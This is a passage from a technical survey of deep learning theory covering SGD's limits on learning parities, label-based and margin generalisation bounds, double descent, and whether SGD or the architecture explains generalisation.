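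This statistical-query lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the data only through a polynomial number of averages, each with a small error. Parities of only k coordinates are easier, but the computation needed still grows quickly with k. Allen-Zhu and Li trained two-layer networks on the product of six unknown coordinates out of 40, with 5,000 samples. The typical correlation in this case is about 0.0005, while averaging over 5,000 samples leaves an error of about 0.014. Across widths from 200 to 100,000 and many training settings, the test error never fell below 0.69, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Yet they could construct a network of 200 neurons with an error of 0.011.

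Other algorithms learn parities easily. Each sample gives one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and slightly more than d samples are usually enough to solve for the subset. SGD with small batches can also avoid the statistical-query bound, because it uses individual samples instead of averages. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *On the Universality of Deep Learning*, prove that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time, as is the case for parities, then SGD also learns that class on some network of polynomial size.

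Abbe and Sandon design their networks' connections and starting weights so that SGD's updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't show what SGD does on a standard architecture with random starting weights. They also show that this universality fails when SGD averages each gradient over a large enough batch.

The cryptographic lower bounds mentioned earlier also apply to these networks, because they cover every polynomial-time algorithm. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. Suppose SGD could efficiently learn to predict such a function with 60% accuracy on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy on truly random outputs would stay at 50%, so measuring its accuracy would distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, and the function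 would not be pseudorandom. Small networks of fixed depth can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If they are right, even a specially designed architecture can't let SGD learn all of these functions efficiently.

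## Guarantees compared with observed generalisation

The convergence theorems hold for any labels, so an explanation of accuracy on new data has to use something the theorems don't, such as how the labels relate to the inputs. Some newer bounds do this, but trained networks also behave in ways these bounds don't predict, and researchers disagree about why so many networks with zero training loss are accurate on new data.

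### A bound calculated from the labels

For two-layer ReLU networks, the label-based bound of Arora and colleagues is

population loss ≤ √(2 · yᵀH⁻¹y / n), plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀ρ))/n).

Here y is the list of labels, H is the infinite-width Gram matrix H∞ and ρ is the failure probability. The network must be very wide, start from small weights and train until it nearly fits the data. The loss can be any function between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. If the labels are +1 and −1, the same expression bounds the share of new inputs that the network misclassifies.

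The proof bounds the gap between population and training loss by B · √(2/n), where B is the total distance the weights move. Near initialisation, the network behaves like a linear model, and gradient descent changes the weights by Z·H⁻¹y, where the columns of Z are the gradients of the n predictions. Since ZᵀZ is approximately H, B is approximately √(yᵀH⁻¹y), which gives a bound of approximately √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

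If vᵢ is the eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ, then yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ. Labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore make the bound larger, as well as slowing training.

For two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians, the eigenvalues of H are 0.98 and 0.018. If both labels are 1, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2/0.98, and the main term of the bound is about 1.4. If the labels are 1 and −1, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2/0.018, and the main term is about 10.4. Both values exceed 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing in either case. The second value is larger because the weights have to move about seven times as far to give these two inputs opposite labels as to give them the same label.

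With more samples, the bound can become informative. If the labels are a linear function of the inputs with a coefficient vector of length 1, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 for any number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the main term is then at most about 0.042.

For random labels of +1 and −1, by contrast, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of all the 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, because every diagonal entry of H is ½, so the sum of their inverses is at least 2n. The main term is then typically 2 or more, however large the training set is, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for random labels.

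### How closely the bound follows measured error

Arora and colleagues tested these predictions on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each dataset. Their networks had 10,000 hidden neurons, far fewer than the theorem requires. Training was slower on random labels than on true ones, and slowest on labels chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

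They then replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with random ones. The main term of the bound rose with the test error, and they write that it "almost matches the trend".

The bound's value is much less accurate than its trend. With fully random labels, the test error is about 50%, while the main term is about 2 or more. If 10% of the labels are random, a perfect predictor disagrees with only 5% of the test labels, but the random part of the labels alone adds at least 0.38n to the average of yᵀH⁻¹y, which brings the main term to about 0.87. The bound is therefore most useful when the labels contain little noise.

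The network's width doesn't appear in the bound. This helps explain why a very wide network need not overfit, but not why a wider network might do better than a narrower one.

### Faster rates with a margin

The 2025 bound for deep ReLU classifiers by Li and colleagues, of order L⁶/(γ²n), assumes a margin γ instead of a positive λ₀. For deep networks, this means that there is a direction W* in weight space, of total length 1, such that for every training sample

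yᵢ · ⟨W*, ∇f(W₀; xᵢ)⟩ ≥ γ.

W₀ denotes the starting weights. The condition is weaker than requiring λ₀ to be positive. When random labels reduce γ to about 1/√n, the quantity 1/(γ²n) no longer shrinks as n grows, so this bound also gives no guarantee for such labels.

The rate proved by Li and colleagues has the best possible dependence on n and γ, up to logarithmic factors. Taheri and colleagues had reached the same rate for deep networks with smooth activations, but with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the network's change on a finite grid of inputs, which requires a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of grid points. That number grows exponentially with depth, so the required width grows only polynomially.

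The theorem still requires enormous networks. A width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough for the training guarantee, but the guarantee for new data requires a width larger by a factor of n³ times the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Li and colleagues checked the rate on a synthetic task in which the label depends on two of d coordinates and the bound is of order d²/n. In networks with 128 neurons, the test error was about 0.15 · d²/n, which agrees with the predicted scaling. However, the task was tiny. With d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, and 64 independent samples include about 63% of them.

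### The dispute over uniform convergence

Both bounds rely on uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and population loss for every network in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that this approach can fail even if the set contains only the networks that training typically produces.

Their argument works for a linear classifier whose inputs consist of a signal and a large amount of noise. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples and 10 million noise coordinates, and the learner adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Suppose also that the signal contributes 4 to the score for the correct class, and each input's noise has a squared length of 32. A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training set, so it changes the score by only about 0.3. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new inputs.

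Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a new training set that is exactly as likely as the original. The classifier gets every sample in the new set wrong, because the noise now contributes −32. A uniform bound has to hold for most training sets and for all the classifiers that training typically produces. It must therefore allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points, although the classifier's population error is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to separate two spheres. They also found that some published bounds increase with the number of training samples, while the test error falls.

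One reply is that the failure in this example is harmless, because the classifier does worse on the reversed set than on new data. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed limiting the bound to predictors with zero training error, which excludes the problem because the classifier misclassifies every point in the reversed set. They showed that such a bound can explain successful interpolation (fitting the training data exactly) in a linear regression problem.

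Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor that behaves much like the trained one. In the example, deleting the weights on the noise leaves a classifier that uses only the signal and agrees with the original on almost all new inputs. These replies show that uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation. But their clearest successes are in linear problems, where it is easier to identify the right set of predictors or simpler predictor.

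### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson shows it by widening every layer of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100 and measuring the test loss. He traces reports of the effect back to 1989 and notes that it also occurs in random forests and linear models.

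One of his examples is a linear model in which every feature equals the label plus independent noise. The table gives approximate test errors for a version of this example with 100 training samples, where the labels and the noise both have variance 1. If several weight settings fit the data exactly, the model uses the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

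| Features | Fits the training data exactly | Mean squared test error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 50 | no | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 95 | no | 0.26 | 0.010 |
| 105 | yes | 0.32 | 0.009 |
| 200 | yes | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

With about 100 features, the model can barely fit 100 labels, so it needs large weights, which also amplify the noise in new inputs. With 1,000 features, it can fit the labels with small weights spread over many features, and the noise in those features averages out. Part of the improvement comes from the extra information in the added features, which also lowers the best possible error. But the peak in test error near 100 features comes entirely from how the model fits the data.

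Adding parameters doesn't always improve generalisation. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases, meaning preferences for some solutions over others that fit equally well. It also cites work in which the error curve can be given any number of peaks, depending on how the data interact with these preferences.

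### Gradient descent or the architecture

Zero training loss doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) shows that SGD can end at a global minimum that generalises badly if it starts from weights constructed using only the training inputs, without their labels. SGD seems to avoid such minima when it starts from ordinary random weights.

A common explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others even though the loss doesn't favour them. In the linear example, it reaches the smallest-norm solution. For nonlinear networks, the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the theoretical understanding of generalisation as still limited. The specially constructed starting points also show that this bias isn't enough for good generalisation without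 a suitable initialisation.

Other researchers attribute generalisation mostly to the architecture. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a 13-layer convolutional network generalised far better than a linear model when trained with each of 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used no optimiser and instead drew random weights until a network classified every training sample correctly. On small training sets, these networks were about as accurate as networks trained by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, that networks that generalise well fill much more of the space of weights with zero training error than networks that generalise poorly.

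Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison between SGD and random sampling with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started as a random number between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed about the same.

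The large starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produce large outputs, which make the loss and its gradient tiny as soon as the network classifies every sample correctly, so training almost stops. Scaling a layer's weights doesn't affect random sampling, because it doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications.

In these experiments, the architecture alone raised accuracy far above the 50% expected from guessing, and SGD raised it further. Greater width helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth made both methods less accurate, which they attribute to the architecture. The experiments used very small training sets because random sampling quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. A random two-class labelling matches 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each additional label doubles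 the number of attempts needed.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simpler problem related to linear networks, randomly sampled solutions that fit the data generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth, so the effect probably depends on the task and the architecture.

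### Why random networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that random networks that fit the data can generalise if a small network of width m₀ and depth L₀ closely approximates the true function. They pick a network uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width m and depth L that have weights in a fixed range and fit n training samples. With high probability, this network is noticeably wrong on at most a fraction of order m₀L₀mL/n of new inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

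The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. Only the weights leading into the neurons that copy the small network, about m₀mL of them, have to stay near particular values. The other weights can vary freely. These copies therefore fill about e^(−c·m₀mL) of the weight space, where c grows with L₀.

A network that is wrong on a share Δ of inputs fits n random samples with probability (1 − Δ)ⁿ, or about e^(−Δn). When Δn is much larger than c·m₀mL, the accurate copies take up far more space than the networks with error Δ. For example, suppose a network of width 5 and depth 2 explains the data, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound becomes useful at a few hundred thousand samples, although the large network has about 10 million weights.

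This supports the architectural explanation without relying on gradient descent. But the bound gets weaker as the large network gets wider, so it can't explain why extra width improves accuracy. It also weakens quickly when the labels are noisy. If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound is of order mε, where m is the width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of the labels corrupted, that is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

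### Preferring simple functions

Wilson argues that a model generalises if it can represent almost anything but is biased towards simple functions, and that neither the optimiser nor a neural network is essential. He calls this a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule any function out. His example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial stays almost straight, but it can still use high powers to fit noise exactly. In three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a second-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, for every amount of training data he tried.

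He also points to a long-established bound that makes this idea precise. Before seeing the data, give every possible predictor h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the population error of every h is at most

training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/ρ))/(2n)).

If P(h) is larger for simpler predictors, log(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the number of bits in a compressed file that stores h. The number of weights doesn't matter as long as the trained network compresses well. Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees, with 95% confidence, a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights. The simple formula would give the same figure for a network with no training errors only if the network compressed to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

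The formula also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Random labels in ten classes for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them can't usually be compressed to fewer bits than that. The square root is then about 1.07, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

This is good evidence that large networks can be simple in a precise sense. But the bound describes a network that has already been trained and compressed, and doesn't explain why training found a compressible one. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy a larger share of the weight space in larger models, but he considers it an open question why larger models are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He also cites the experiment by Chiang and colleagues as evidence that generalisation doesn't require SGD's bias. Peleg and Hein's results suggest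 that this bias can still improve accuracy a lot.

### Learning rules and memorising facts

A useful model may need to learn general rules and also remember exceptions, such as irregular verbs. Most of this work treats the memorisation of random labels as harmless at best, but *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task that requires both generalisation and memorisation. The inputs are random vectors with d coordinates. For most samples, the label is the sign of a fixed linear function, which is the rule. The remaining fraction ε of samples have random labels, which are the facts. The learner doesn't know which samples are which, and has to apply the rule to new inputs while reproducing every fact.

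Kernel regression can both learn the rule and store corrections for individual training samples, but a linear classifier can't do both well. When the input dimension d is large, two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, and the kernel's value for them is almost linear in their dot product. The nonlinear part of the kernel matters only when an input is compared with itself. The linear part can therefore learn the rule, while the nonlinear part stores a separate correction for each training sample, with little effect on predictions for new inputs.

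Let μ₁² be the strength of the linear part, μ⋆² that of the nonlinear part, and λ a penalty on large weights. With squared error, the rule is learned best when

(λ + μ⋆²)/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.94. If μ⋆²/μ₁² equals 0.94, the best penalty is zero, and the kernel reproduces every fact while learning the rule as well as any kernel in this class can. A kernel based on random ReLU features has a ratio of 0.36, so it needs a positive penalty to learn the rule best, and that penalty stops it from reproducing some facts. If the ratio is above 0.94, the kernel reproduces every fact but learns the rule less well.

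With 2.2 samples per coordinate, the best kernel's error on the rule is 20.8%, close to the lowest error any method can achieve, 20.1%. The ratio between the two errors grows with more data, because the kernel's error falls as 1/√(n/d) and the lowest possible error falls as 1/(n/d). At 100 samples per coordinate, the formulas give about 3.1% for the kernel and 0.7% for the lowest possible error. Nobody knows whether a network that learns features can match the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

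These results also show how pessimistic the label-based bound can be. With 10% random labels, its main term is at least about 0.87 for any number of samples, yet these kernels fit every random label and still learn the rule more accurately as the number of samples grows.

Farné and colleagues then tested trained networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. The rule to learn was how to distinguish cats from dogs, and the facts to memorise were random labels on 1,228 cars. After training each network, they froze its hidden layers and refitted the output layer with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs made the network fail to reproduce many of the facts. Learned features in a two-layer convolutional network reduced this trade-off between accuracy and memorisation. In a four-layer network with a similar number of weights, the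 output layer with the best test accuracy still reproduced every fact. Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the improvement, and their theory of fixed kernels doesn't explain how training produces such features.
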